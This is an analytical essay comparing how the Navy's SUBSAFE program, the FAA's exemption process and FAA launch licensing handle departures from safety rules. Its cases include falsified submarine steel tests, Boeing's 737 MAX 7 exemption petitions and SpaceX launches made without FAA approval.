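A temporary departure ends with a repair. The form has spaces for the date when the crew expects to clear the departure and the date when temporary approval expires. The crew must also request approval for a permanent departure, which accepts the condition as it is, perhaps because cutting out a slightly misshapen part would do more harm than leaving it in place.

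Each departure has a serial number, and waivers and deviations stay on file with the boat's weld records and test results. The Navy calls these records "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact based on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. When the crew in the example repeats the pressure test, it follows a procedure called re-entry control. Someone must authorize and plan the job, an independent person must review the paperwork, and nobody can close the job until all the certifications are complete.

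The Navy also tries to apply its inspection rules only where the danger exists. NAVSEA's *JFMM Rev D Change 1 Change Synopsis*, which lists changes to the fleet's maintenance manual, clarifies that a boat with one particular expired inspection can still operate on the surface without a departure or waiver. But a crew that is late checking the hull surface where a rescue vehicle would attach needs NAVSEA to approve a major departure.

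The program depends on people reporting their mistakes. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine holds about 140 formal meetings a year to examine errors in non-nuclear work. Under an agreement with the union, managers can discipline workers who hide mistakes, but they can't use the meetings' findings to discipline a worker. Army captains who admitted to missed training had no such protection.

### How the auditors check a boat

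NAVSEA's submarine safety office audits every organization that does SUBSAFE work, including NAVSEA's own headquarters. It also audits each boat after construction and after any maintenance period longer than six months. For shorter periods, the organization that did the work audits itself, and so does the fleet command responsible for the boat.

When certifying a boat after maintenance, the auditors check a broad sample of the work and then trace at least three critical components through their history. For a valve, they ask who installed it, whether that person had the right training, who witnessed its test and where the metal came from. The Navy must settle certain audit findings before the crew can begin its final dockside rehearsal for sea trials.

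These audits connect a certificate to particular parts and tests, so a shipyard can't pass them just by stating that it followed the rules. However, the evidence is mostly records of earlier tests, which the auditors don't normally repeat.

The program also had weaknesses that the Navy had to correct. The Navy did not set up the division that audits boats before sea trials until 1985, 22 years after the loss of Thresher. Between 1986 and 1988, a senior group reviewed the whole program because incidents in shipyards suggested that people were losing their focus on safety.

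### Why submarines needed fewer waivers than the shuttle

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board presented SUBSAFE as a model for NASA. It wrote that SUBSAFE requirements were achievable and that the Navy granted few waivers, whereas NASA's requirements were "more easily waived". It took much of this comparison from NASA's 2002 report, in places almost word for word, so the two reports are not independent evidence. The comparison also includes no count of submarine departures to compare with the shuttle's 3,233 waivers for critical items.

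The claim that departures were few is most accurate for new submarines. According to NASA, the Navy rarely waives a SUBSAFE requirement for a boat under construction but does accept departures on boats in service after careful analysis. Boats in service are the fairer comparison for the shuttles, which had been flying for two decades.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the two organizations wrote their rules. NASA's fail-safe rule made waivers inevitable because some parts of the shuttle, such as the heat shield, had no backup. A submarine's hull has no backup either, but NASA's team found no single Navy document setting general requirements for redundancy. The Navy bases the specification for each new class of submarine on those of earlier classes, adding what it has learned from building and operating them. Builders are therefore mostly meeting standards that other builders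 have already met, whereas NASA had only one shuttle design to learn from.

The Navy can also change a burdensome rule instead of waiving it. While designing the Virginia class, NAVSEA and its contractors looked for ways to reduce the cost of safety requirements without weakening their intent. One way was to approve equivalent methods, which builders could then use without needing a departure.

The people who approve departures also have less reason to hurry. The engineering directorate owns the technical requirements, and the safety office checks compliance. A manager responsible for delivering a submarine on time can't waive a SUBSAFE requirement or adjust it to suit one project. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered this separation crucial, and the shuttle program lacked it.

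The Navy does not fully separate safety oversight from program management. The executive in charge of building submarines makes the final decision to certify a new boat, after consulting the engineering and safety offices. For boats in service, the safety office and the program managers report to the same deputy commander. But many senior managers and designers go to sea on a submarine's trials, so they share some of the risk they have accepted. Each year, NAVSEA's staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

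With fewer rules to waive, the experts can give each request more attention. Departures would be harder to keep rare if SUBSAFE covered every hazard on a submarine, including those for which the Navy had no tested solution.

### What the record of losses can prove

The Navy lost another nuclear submarine, USS Scorpion, in May 1968, nearly five years after it created SUBSAFE, but Scorpion had not yet received SUBSAFE certification. No other US nuclear submarine had sunk at sea by 2003, when the Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its comparison.

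Two losses are too few to show much about a trend. Suppose that the risk of losing a submarine stayed the same every year from 1960 to 2003. If two losses fell at random in those 44 years, the chance that both would fall in the first ten is

(10/44)² ≈ 0.05.

The risk probably fell after the 1960s, but the 5% figure overstates the evidence because the ten-year period was chosen after the dates of the losses were known. However, the nuclear fleet was still small in the early 1960s, which makes two losses in that decade more surprising.

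Even if the risk fell, SUBSAFE may not have been the only reason. The Navy was also gaining experience with nuclear submarines and replacing old designs with better ones. Until a boat passed its new certification, the Navy limited its depth and maneuvers, and those limits may have prevented accidents. Because the Navy was bringing the whole fleet into the program, no comparable group of boats stayed outside it long enough to show what would have happened without it.

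The stronger argument for SUBSAFE is that its methods fit the hazard. A bad weld or valve can flood a submarine, and careful inspection can find one before the boat dives. But this works only if the inspection records are true.

### Falsified steel tests at the Bradken foundry

For about three decades, the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines, a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, sold metal that had failed its tests. The Navy required the tests to show that the steel in submarine hulls would not fail in situations such as a collision. Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, falsified the results. The Press Herald reported that she did so from 1985 through 2017, and that the castings went to the shipbuilders Electric Boat and Newport News.

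According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), Thomas falsified test results for more than 240 productions of steel, which represented about half of the foundry's castings for the Navy and affected 30 submarines.

The departure procedure couldn't catch this fraud, because it starts only when somebody reports a failure to meet a requirement. The audits had a similar weakness. In NASA's example of an audit, one question was where to find the toughness test data for a component's batch of metal. An auditor who asked this about a casting with falsified data would have found passing results. In 2002, 17 years into the fraud, NASA listed the checks on Electric Boat's suppliers among the strengths of the Navy's system.

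In May 2017 a laboratory employee noticed that someone had altered test cards. Bradken, which had bought the foundry in 2008, told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested that fraud had not caused them. According to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), the company admitted that its misleading statements had hindered the Navy's investigation. Prosecutors said they had no evidence that Bradken's managers knew of the fraud before 2017.

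Bradken accepted responsibility and agreed to improve its controls, and the government agreed to drop a criminal charge after three years if the company kept to the terms. Thomas pleaded guilty to fraud in November 2021. In February 2022 a judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine.

By then the Navy had spent nearly $14 million on the problem, including 50,000 hours of engineering work to assess the parts and the risk to the submarines. It also took steps to keep the submarines operating safely, including monitoring some of the substandard parts. The engineering assessment was much the same as the analysis a departure request would have required, but for some castings it was done decades late.

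The judge thought Thomas had acted as if "she knew better than those who set the standards". An engineer who believes a standard is too strict can request a departure or argue for changing the standard. If the foundry had reported its failed tests in the 1980s, the Navy would have learned that either the standard or the foundry's process needed attention. It could then have rejected the castings, limited their use or found another supplier.

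The fraud also weakens the argument from the loss record. The Navy lost no certified submarine during those three decades, even though some contained steel that didn't meet its requirements, so the absence of losses can't show that boats complied. It may partly reflect generous safety margins, or how rarely submarines suffer the kind of collision the steel was supposed to withstand.

Independent retesting would probably have exposed the fraud much sooner. If half of the batches were bad and an outside laboratory had retested five batches chosen at random, the chance of finding no bad batch would have been 0.5⁵, or about 3%. This assumes the foundry had to hand over real samples from the batches the Navy chose.

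## FAA exemptions: public petitions and an equivalent level of safety

The Federal Aviation Administration usually publishes a request for an exemption and lets anyone comment before it decides, whereas the Navy decides in private whether to accept a departure on a submarine, so outsiders cannot object beforehand. When Boeing asked the FAA in 2023 to let it put a new airliner into service with a known defect, pilots and retired government engineers publicly disputed the company's safety argument.

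### From petition to decision

Part 11 of the aviation regulations sets out the exemption procedure as questions and answers, but *A Quick Guide to Exemptions* (2011) says this style makes it "no less regulatory" than other rules. An applicant must file 120 days before it needs the relief. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the petition to cite each section at issue, explain how much relief the applicant wants and why, and include a summary that the FAA can publish.

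The applicant must also explain how the exemption would benefit the public as a whole, and show either that it would not adversely affect safety or that it would provide a level of safety at least equal to the rule's. In its guidance, the FAA summarizes this by saying that it may grant an exemption that is in the public interest and provides an equivalent level of safety.

A rule might require an aircraft to carry its flight manual so that the pilot can consult it. A small drone has nowhere to put a manual and nobody on board to read it. If the operator keeps the manual beside the pilot on the ground, the pilot can still consult it and the public loses no protection. An operator that wanted to do without a manual to save printing costs would not have shown that doing so is as safe.

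Elsewhere in aviation, cost can be the main argument for relief. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, an airport seeking relief from certain firefighting rules must show that the rules would be "unreasonably costly, burdensome, or impractical". In a Part 11 petition, cost can support the claim that relief is in the public interest, but the applicant must still address safety.

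The FAA publishes the summary in the Federal Register and usually allows 20 days for comments. It can skip this step for good cause, after considering whether a grant would set a precedent, whether it has granted identical relief before, whether delay would harm the applicant, and whether the applicant filed on time. The last factor discourages companies from filing late and then claiming urgency. Even when the FAA invites comments, outsiders have little time to study an engineering argument.

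The FAA places its written decision in the docket and keeps a database of exemptions that anyone can search by company or regulation. It can change the conditions of a grant at the holder's request or on its own initiative. To extend an exemption, the holder must petition again at least 120 days before it expires.

An applicant whose petition is denied has 60 days to ask for reconsideration. The applicant must either present a significant new fact and explain why it was left out before, or show that the FAA made an important factual error or misread a law, regulation or precedent. Part 11 gives no similar right to a commenter who thinks the FAA was wrong to grant a petition. It also includes no check on whether exemption holders obey the conditions.

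The FAA can't grant an exemption from a statute, or from a regulation that implements a statutory requirement. A company that wants such relief has to persuade Congress to change the law. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wants FAA to exempt Max 7 from safety rules* describes how Boeing did this in 2022, when a 2020 law blocked certification of two new models without modern crew-alerting systems. Boeing CEO Dave Calhoun threatened to cancel one of the models, the MAX 10, and Congress amended the law. Boeing did not have to show the FAA an equivalent level of safety to get that relief.

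### Special conditions, waivers and emergencies

Exemptions differ from other ways of adjusting aviation rules, such as special conditions, which usually add requirements. If a manufacturer puts a new kind of battery in an aircraft and the existing rules don't deal adequately with its fire risk, the FAA writes an extra rule for that design. It normally invites comments first, but it can invite them afterwards if asking earlier would significantly delay delivery of the aircraft, because it considers such a delay contrary to the public interest.

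To request a waiver under particular rules, such as those for small drones, an applicant files a standard form instead of a petition. Waivers of space-launch rules have a separate procedure.

A pilot whose cabin is filling with smoke has no time to apply for an exemption. Section 91.3 of the regulations allows the pilot in command to break the general flight rules in an emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as needed to deal with it. The FAA can then ask for a written report. The pilot could turn toward the nearest runway without waiting for a controller's permission, but could not use the smoke to excuse an earlier decision to take off with too little fuel.

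When a pilot departs from a rule in an emergency, nobody approves the particular case beforehand, so the departure is not a formal exception. It also differs from silent noncompliance, because a regulation already allows it and the pilot may have to explain it. Pilots who know they may lawfully break a rule to save the aircraft have less reason to conceal it. This arrangement suits events that last minutes, whereas a manufacturer with a design problem that will take years to fix has time to petition for an exemption.

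| Route | When the decision comes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Before the departure, on a petition that the FAA usually publishes | Relieves a named party of a regulation |
| Special condition | Before the FAA approves the design | Adds a rule for one aircraft design |
| Waiver | Before the departure, on a standard form | Relieves the holder of a rule that provides for waivers |
| Emergency departure | During the emergency, by the pilot | Allows what the emergency requires, with a report if the FAA asks |

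### The defect in the MAX 7's engine inlet

The engine inlet is the ring at the front of the pod around a jet engine. In icy air, an anti-ice system heats it so that ice doesn't build up and break off into the engine. On older 737s, which have metal inlets, leaving the system on in dry air wastes energy but does no damage. The 737 MAX has a carbon composite inlet, which can overheat under the same conditions.

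In June 2023 the FAA received a report that flight tests and analysis had shown the inlet could fail and come off if a crew left the system on in dry air for more than five minutes at certain combinations of altitude, temperature and engine power. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023) describes the possible consequences. Debris could break a window and depressurize the cabin, or hit the wing or tail and cause the crew to lose control. The damaged aircraft would also have much more drag, so on some flights it could run out of fuel before reaching an airport. The FAA had no reports of an inlet failing this way in service.

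MAX 8s and MAX 9s were already carrying passengers. In August 2023 the FAA ordered airlines to amend their flight manuals to prohibit pilots from using engine anti-ice in flight unless they were in icing conditions or expected them. It also barred airlines from dispatching an aircraft with an anti-ice valve locked open. The FAA considered the danger urgent enough to issue the order before taking public comment. It estimated that changing the documents would take one hour and cost $85 per aircraft, or $34,170 for all 402 affected aircraft registered in the United States.

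The instruction cost little to carry out because it changed only what pilots had to do. They had to remember to turn the system off, because no alert would warn them if they left it on.

The FAA had not yet certified the MAX 7, a smaller model, and the plane had to meet every applicable rule before it could carry passengers. So in late 2023 Boeing petitioned for a temporary exemption. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023) lists the sections involved, which cover materials, structural protection, engine installation, system safety, and long flights far from an airport. Boeing wanted relief until 31 May 2026 to design and certify a fix. Until then, MAX 7 pilots would follow the same instruction as pilots of the larger models.

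### Equivalent to what?

Boeing argued that the MAX had flown more than 6.5 million hours since 2017 without losing any parts to an overheated inlet. This record is reassuring, particularly because crews flew most of those hours before the FAA told them to turn the system off. But it can't show that the danger was as small as Boeing claimed. As with the shuttle's 24 safe flights, the record sets only an upper limit on the risk. At 95% confidence, the limit per hour is about three divided by the hours flown:

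3 / 6,500,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one failure every 2.2 million hours. Boeing called the scenario "extremely improbable", a term that FAA guidance generally equates with about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that from the record alone, the fleet would have needed about three billion hours without a failure. A record of no lost parts also doesn't rule out heat damage, and in January 2024 Boeing was still inspecting aircraft for it.

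For most of the rules at issue, Boeing relied on a risk calculation instead. It said an inlet would break up only after several independent failures under particular conditions. Two retired FAA safety engineers, Joe Jacobsen and Mike Dostert, disagreed. "A pilot forgetting to turn it off, that's all it takes," Jacobsen told The Spokesman-Review. Both engineers advised the Foundation for Aviation Safety, founded by former Boeing manager Ed Pierson.

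Both sides had a valid point. An inlet wouldn't come off every time a pilot forgot, because the altitude, temperature and power also had to be wrong. But an aircraft can meet those conditions on a normal flight, so calling them failures makes the scenario sound less likely than it is.

The foundation's main objection was to the use of a probability at all. Suppose that crews leave the system on too long once in 10,000 flight hours, and that one such lapse in 100,000 ends in disaster. The combined rate is

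10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

which would meet the one-in-a-billion standard. One of the rules from which Boeing wanted relief, however, prohibits designs in which a single failure can cause an accident. Under that rule, the foundation argued, an engineer must assume that the pilot has forgotten and then show that something else prevents the accident. The chance of forgetting drops out of the calculation, and the design would need a safeguard that the MAX 7 didn't have. A forgotten switch could also overheat both engines' inlets at once, so having a second engine gave less protection than usual.

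Boeing also argued that the MAX 7 would be no less safe than the MAX 8 and MAX 9. This was probably true, but under Part 11 an applicant that claims equal safety must compare its proposal with the rule, and the larger models didn't meet the rule either. Part 11 alternatively allows an applicant to argue that an exemption would not adversely affect safety. This wording suited Boeing better because it could compare the MAX 7 with the aircraft already flying. Part 11 doesn't specify which comparison to use when the existing fleet has the same defect.

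John Cox, a pilot and independent safety consultant, accepted the instruction for the existing fleet but recommended that the FAA refuse the petition. The only alternative for the MAX 8 and MAX 9 had been to ground them, which he thought excessive, while the alternative for the MAX 7 was to wait. Cox also thought the instruction created a new danger, because a crew flying in and out of cloud tops might turn the system off, get distracted and pick up ice, which the engine would ingest when they turned the system back on.

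An FAA manager who had approved other MAX exemptions also opposed this petition, Broderick reported in *FAA Faces Tough Choice On Latest 737-7 Exemption Request*, an Aviation Week article that bay982 (2024) reposted on a pilots' forum. One expert's opposition was not enough to defeat a petition.

According to the same article, the foundation pointed out that the 737 lacked a modern crew-alerting system because of earlier exceptions. Pilots were therefore less likely to notice that they had left the anti-ice system on. The new exemption would have relied on their memory in an aircraft that already lacked a possible reminder. A reviewer who looked only at the anti-ice petition could easily have missed this.

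### Withdrawal and certification

At the end of 2023, observers expected the FAA to grant the petition as early as January, according to The Chronicle's *Under pressure, Boeing drops request for 737 MAX 7 safety exemption*. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The panel was unrelated to the anti-ice system, but the accident put Boeing's safety record under intense scrutiny.

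Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, asked the FAA on 24 January to deny the petition. Duckworth (2024) objected that Boeing wanted to certify an airliner in which one human error could be catastrophic, and that granting the request would reduce the company's incentive to fix the problem. She met Calhoun the next day for 90 minutes. On 29 January Boeing withdrew the petition and said it would build a fix into the aircraft before certification. In a statement, it still maintained that the exemption followed "established FAA processes to ensure safe operation" (Deccan Herald, *Boeing withdraws bid for safety exemption for Boeing 737 MAX 7*, 2024).

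The FAA therefore never decided whether the petition met its tests. The public docket let critics read Boeing's argument and answer it before the FAA could rule. But the timing suggests that political pressure after the blowout, more than the comments, made Boeing withdraw the petition. If that unrelated accident had not happened when it did, the FAA might well have granted the exemption despite the same objections.

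The delay led Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 302 MAX 7s, to remove the model from its plans for 2024. According to Duckworth, Calhoun was "very confident" that Boeing would have a fix before 2026, but the FAA did not certify the aircraft until 3 August 2026. FAA (2026) lists a redesigned anti-ice system among the changes it required and says the changes prevent the inlet from overheating. Boeing (2026) said it and Southwest were preparing for delivery of the first aircraft.

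Certification came about two months after the exemption would have expired. Boeing had other work to finish on the MAX 7, and with the exemption it might have completed the anti-ice design earlier or later than it did. But at the same pace, it would have had to ask for an extension.

The withdrawal did nothing for the aircraft already in service. Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for the American Airlines pilots' union, told The Chronicle that hundreds of aircraft still depended "on pilot memory to avoid a failure". Boeing planned to retrofit them once it had a fix, but had no timetable at the time of the withdrawal.

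### Temporary relief that lasts for years

Duckworth told Calhoun that the FAA had never certified a new aircraft with a known fault. This is correct only if "fault" means an acknowledged danger, because the FAA has given Boeing time to correct other known failures of the MAX 7 to meet its rules. Broderick reported in *Boeing Granted Exemption On 737-7 Yaw Damper Software* that, in one case, the FAA gave Boeing 42 months to fix noncompliant software for the yaw damper, which steadies the aircraft's side-to-side motion.

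The foundation complained more broadly that such exemptions had become common over two decades and were too easy to extend, so manufacturers no longer felt much pressure to comply. Broderick gives the example of the 767 freighter. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, the FAA tightened its rules on tank safety, including the separation of wiring that could ignite fuel vapor. The 767's fuel-measuring system didn't meet the newest rules, which date from 2008.

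In 2012 Boeing asked for an exemption for the 767, partly because compliance would stop deliveries for three years when production was already nearing its end. The FAA gave it three years to develop a compliant system. In 2014 Boeing had no new design, and the FAA granted its request for relief until 2019, when Boeing expected to stop making commercial 767s. In 2017 Boeing was still selling the freighter, and the FAA granted its request for relief until the end of 2027.

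Dostert, who was still at the FAA, opposed the last request. The agency overruled him, and in June 2018 he recorded his dissent under a union procedure. He noted that Boeing was building a military tanker version of the 767 on the same production line and had made it fully compliant. He argued that another exemption would reward Boeing for not complying and influence how it dealt with other faults.

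The forecast on which Boeing based its request also proved too low. Boeing had expected to deliver about 11 freighters a year under the last exemption, or about 90 in total. It delivered 94 from 2019 to 2023 alone and had orders for 27 more, for a total about a third higher than forecast. The FAA could have limited the exemption to 90 aircraft, much as the military limits a deviation to a set number of units. Boeing would then have had to return with an updated argument when sales exceeded its forecast.

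The same thing may be happening with the MAX 7. In 2023 Boeing asked for relief until March 2027 for an electronic unit that controls the flaps and slats on the wings, according to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2023). BoltFlight's *Boeing seeks 2-year FAA exemption extension for 737 MAX 7* reports that the FAA approved the exemption and that Boeing has since asked for two more years. The problem apparently affects only software for tests on the ground, so the extension may be harmless. Boeing wants it because certification took longer than expected, a reason a company can give for almost any temporary exemption.

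An extension can sometimes help safety. Boeing also wanted an exemption for the unit that controls the yaw damper and stall warnings so that it could introduce an improved system for measuring the aircraft's angle to the airflow. Without the exemption, it argued, airlines would have to wait for that improvement. If Boeing was right, a refusal would have upheld one safety rule but delayed a different safety feature. The Air Line Pilots Association and the foundation still opposed the request, FlightGlobal reported.

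These examples show that repeated extensions happen, but not how often. Testing the foundation's claim would require counting how many petitions the FAA grants, how many holders ask for more time, and how many comply by the original date. The FAA's database of exemptions would be a place to start, although the number of refusals would have to come from the dockets.

Precedent can also make an exemption easier to extend, because the FAA counts having granted identical relief before as a reason to skip public comment. That makes little sense when a company wants more time because it hasn't kept its promise. A stricter procedure would require public comment on every such extension.

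### From drone exemptions to drone rules

Before the FAA's 2016 rule for small drones took effect, the agency had approved thousands of commercial operators individually. The rule normally requires operators to keep the drone in sight, which prevents long delivery routes and most inspections of distant pipelines. Companies that wanted to fly farther had to ask for waivers or exemptions. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) says that this case-by-case approach greatly limited commercial flights.

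On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, that would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, which only a few operators already have permission to make. An exemption binds its holder, and the FAA can use conditions to keep that holder's drones away from other traffic, but a general rule can also place new duties on people who never asked for relief. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that was not broadcasting its position electronically would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. This duty would not apply to aircraft taking off or landing, in busy airspace around major airports, or over the most densely populated areas.

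More than half of the comments concerned these right-of-way provisions, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The FAA had refused to extend the original comment period, which ended in October 2025, but reopened comments on the subject for two weeks in early 2026.

Experience with individual waivers can't show how well the new arrangement would work in crowded airspace. Ten drones in one area form 45 pairs that could collide, and 100 drones form 4,950. If each waiver holder flies only a few drones on its own route, years of safe flights provide little evidence about flying many drones in the same area. The Government Accountability Office has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

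Writing the rule has also been slow. Congress wanted a proposal by September 2024, and the FAA published it 11 months late. President Trump ordered the agency to finish by 1 February 2026, and it missed that date too. The White House office that reviews regulations received the final rule on 10 July 2026, and the FAA has until 7 December to issue it.

Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, blamed part of the delay on a debate about technology. He said in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* that the department didn't want to be "tied in knots" in a few years because its own rule prevented people from using something better. If the FAA required a particular tracking device, an operator with a better one would have to petition for an exemption.

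## SpaceX's December 2020 test flight: a waiver refused and a launch anyway

Boeing withdrew its MAX 7 petition before the FAA ruled on it, but SpaceX was refused. On 9 December 2020, the FAA denied it a waiver to exceed the legal limit on public risk during a test flight in Texas. SpaceX launched that day anyway, and the FAA did not fine it. In 2023, SpaceX twice requested changes to its launch licenses and launched before the FAA had approved them. The FAA proposed fines for those launches, although they probably posed less danger than the 2020 flight.

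### Risk limits and launch waivers

A company needs an FAA license to launch rockets commercially from the United States, and the license limits the risk a launch may pose to uninvolved people. For Starship, the large rocket SpaceX was testing, the limit was one expected casualty per 10,000 launches, according to SpaceNews. The risk to any one person could not exceed one in a million.

Expected casualties are the chance of an accident multiplied by the average number of people it would hurt. Suppose a prototype has a one-in-ten chance of exploding when it lands, and an explosion in calm weather would hurt 0.0005 people on average. The flight is within the limit:

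0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00005.

If the wind then changes and strengthens the shock wave toward nearby houses, the average might rise to 0.002 people. The flight would then have 0.0002 expected casualties, twice the limit, even though the rocket is unchanged. The FAA calls this hazard far field blast overpressure. The shock wave can damage windows relatively far from an explosion, according to Fox Business' *House panel probes SpaceX launch activities*.

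An operator that can't meet a launch rule may petition for a waiver. The regulation in the eCFR lets the head of the FAA's space office grant one if it is in the public interest and will not jeopardize public safety, property, national security or foreign policy. The operator must file the petition 60 days ahead unless the agency agrees otherwise, according to CustomsMobile's *Filing a petition for waiver*. The FAA (2016) accepted a late petition covering some of SpaceX's cargo flights because it found good cause.

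SpaceX had obtained a waiver for blast risk before. Older rules for expendable rockets capped that hazard alone at 0.00003 expected casualties. The FAA (2013) waived the cap for SpaceX but held the total risk from all hazards to 0.0001. In 2020 SpaceX sought a waiver to exceed what the FAA called "the maximum public risk allowed by federal safety regulations".

### Launch day

The FAA had approved a launch on 8 December, but SpaceX called it off because of an engine problem. By the next day the weather had changed. The fullest account of what followed is The Verge's *SpaceX ignored last-minute warnings from the FAA before December Starship launch* (2021), based on SpaceX's report to the FAA and letters between the two.

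In Florida and California, Air Force officials monitored the weather for SpaceX and told it whether a launch was safe. In Texas, SpaceX was mainly responsible for this itself and had little experience. SpaceX employees spent the day in improvised meetings with FAA officials, who repeatedly rejected the company's weather and launch modeling. At 1:42 p.m., with a countdown running, SpaceX asked the FAA to waive the risk limit. The FAA refused an hour later, and SpaceX paused the countdown.

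Shortly afterward, SpaceX's director of launch operations restarted the countdown, under "the impression that" the company's data was sufficient. Fifteen minutes before liftoff, the FAA told SpaceX the data was insufficient. SpaceX's employees left the meeting for the control room. Minutes before liftoff, an FAA inspector on an open phone line warned the control room that a launch would violate the license. The staff "assumed that the inspector did not have the latest information" and went ahead. The prototype, called SN8, climbed more than six miles and exploded on landing. There were no reports of injuries or damage to homes.

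As with the shuttle's safe flights, the fact that nobody was hurt is almost no evidence that the risk was acceptable. Even a flight with ten times the allowed risk would hurt nobody at least 999 times in 1,000.

Wayne Monteith, who ran the FAA's space office, wrote to SpaceX that its analysis appeared to be "hastily developed to meet a launch window". SpaceX defended its data and criticized the FAA's modeling software, which it said people could manipulate to get better or worse results for the same scenario.

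People briefed on the FAA's inquiry told The Verge that investigators couldn't determine whether SpaceX had violated the license intentionally. SpaceX may have been confused, partly because SN8 launched on an automatic timer and would fly unless somebody stopped it. But SpaceX knew that the FAA had refused its request for a waiver. To think the launch was legal, its managers had to believe that the FAA had since reversed that decision, even though the FAA had told SpaceX in its last two messages that it had not.

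### A pause and no fine

The FAA suspended all testing at the Texas site that could affect public safety until SpaceX had investigated the launch and the agency had approved the company's corrective actions. Fox Business' *SpaceX ignored multiple FAA warnings about December Starship launch* reports that an FAA spokesperson described this as a seven-week pause. SpaceX agreed to more than a dozen measures and proposed to stop the countdown whenever an FAA inspector reported a violation. Later launches also needed a person to give the final "go".

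The pause probably delayed SpaceX by much less than seven weeks. The company had hoped to launch its next prototype, SN9, on 28 January 2021, and launched it on 2 February. Unless SpaceX had chosen the January date with the pause in mind, the inquiry delayed the flight by five days. The FAA announced that it expected to take "no further enforcement action". People involved told The Verge that FAA officials thought grounding a company that was in a hurry would hurt it more than a relatively trivial fine, but this is true only if the grounding causes a real delay.

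In March the FAA added a license condition that Starship prototypes could fly only with an FAA inspector at the site. SpaceX called off a launch on 29 March because the inspector had not arrived, and flew the next day. Two senior members of Congress, Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, still complained that the FAA had let SpaceX investigate itself, and urged the agency to adopt a strict policy that included civil penalties, SpaceNews reported. Monteith told a House hearing in June that he would not have let SpaceX fly again unless he was confident it had changed its procedures.

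### Two launches in 2023

SpaceX's license for one of its Florida launch pads included a communications plan that specified the control room's location and required a poll of the launch team's readiness two hours before liftoff. On 2 May 2023, SpaceX asked to use a new control room and drop that poll. According to the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Civil Penalty* (2024) for this case, the agency told SpaceX on 15 June that it would not approve the new plan before a launch scheduled for 18 June. SpaceX launched on schedule, using the new room and skipping the poll.

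A month later, SpaceX asked to use a new propellant farm (storage tanks for rocket fuel) at another Florida pad. According to the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Civil Penalty* (2024) for the July launch, the agency answered a week later that it would not approve the change in time for the launch. Two days after that answer, SpaceX launched the rocket with fuel from the new farm.

| Launch | What SpaceX asked for | FAA's answer | Launch date | Proposed fine |
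|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN8 | Waiver of the public risk limit, 9 December 2020 | Refused in about an hour | 9 December 2020 | None |
| Indonesian satellite | New control room and no two-hour poll, 2 May 2023 | No approval before launch, 15 and 16 June | 18 June 2023 | $350,000 |
| EchoStar satellite | New propellant farm, 19 July 2023 | No approval before launch, 26 July | 28 July 2023 | $283,009 |

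The FAA (2024) announced the two fines, $633,009 in total, on 17 September 2024. It proposed $175,000 for the control room, $175,000 for the missing poll, and $283,009, the legal maximum per violation, for the propellant farm.

SpaceX rejected all the allegations in a letter to Congress. It argued that no regulation requires a poll two hours before liftoff and that it holds one later, before loading propellant (Wall, 2024, *SpaceX blasts proposed FAA fines in complaint letter to Congress*). This doesn't answer the FAA's argument that an operator must follow its own launch plans, which in SpaceX's case included the earlier poll. The company also argued that moving the control room needed no approval and that military range safety officials had approved the propellant farm, according to Payload's *SpaceX vs. FAA*.

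Musk said SpaceX would sue the FAA for "regulatory overreach". How the case ended is unclear. SpaceX could have paid without disclosing it, as Boeing did, according to Ryan's *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (2026). SpaceX paid an earlier FAA fine of $175,000 in October 2023, according to The Star's *FAA seeks to fine SpaceX $633,000 over 2023 launch requirements* (2024). That fine was for failing to submit data used to estimate the risk of a collision in orbit.

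### Whether the penalties were too small

A company in a hurry has little reason to obey a refusal if obeying would set it back more than ignoring it. Jared Zambrano-Stout, a former official in the FAA's space office, warned after the SN8 launch that failing to enforce licenses would damage the launch industry and its credibility with Congress.

The 2023 fines look small beside the likely cost of waiting. On 20 August the FAA approved the control room and issued a waiver that allowed SpaceX to use the propellant farm for its next astronaut launch. If SpaceX had held each satellite until that date, the delays would have been 63 and 23 days. Dividing each fine by the delay gives

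$350,000 / 63 ≈ $5,600 per day and $283,009 / 23 ≈ $12,300 per day.

Keeping a rocket, a launch team and a customer's satellite waiting would probably cost a company more than that, so launching would have been cheaper even if the fines had been certain. They were not certain, and the FAA proposed them more than a year after the launches. The $175,000 fine over collision data, which the FAA had already proposed in February 2023, evidently did not deter SpaceX that summer.

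The threat of grounding can make a refusal effective, as a larger fine can. SpaceX paid no fine for SN8, yet three months later it gave up a launch attempt because an inspector was absent. By then the FAA had shown that it would ground Starship, and SpaceX needed its cooperation to keep testing. The agency seems to have used this power less firmly in July 2023. According to SpaceX's account in Payload, a letter ordering the company to stand down arrived during the countdown, but the FAA official on the phone did not insist.

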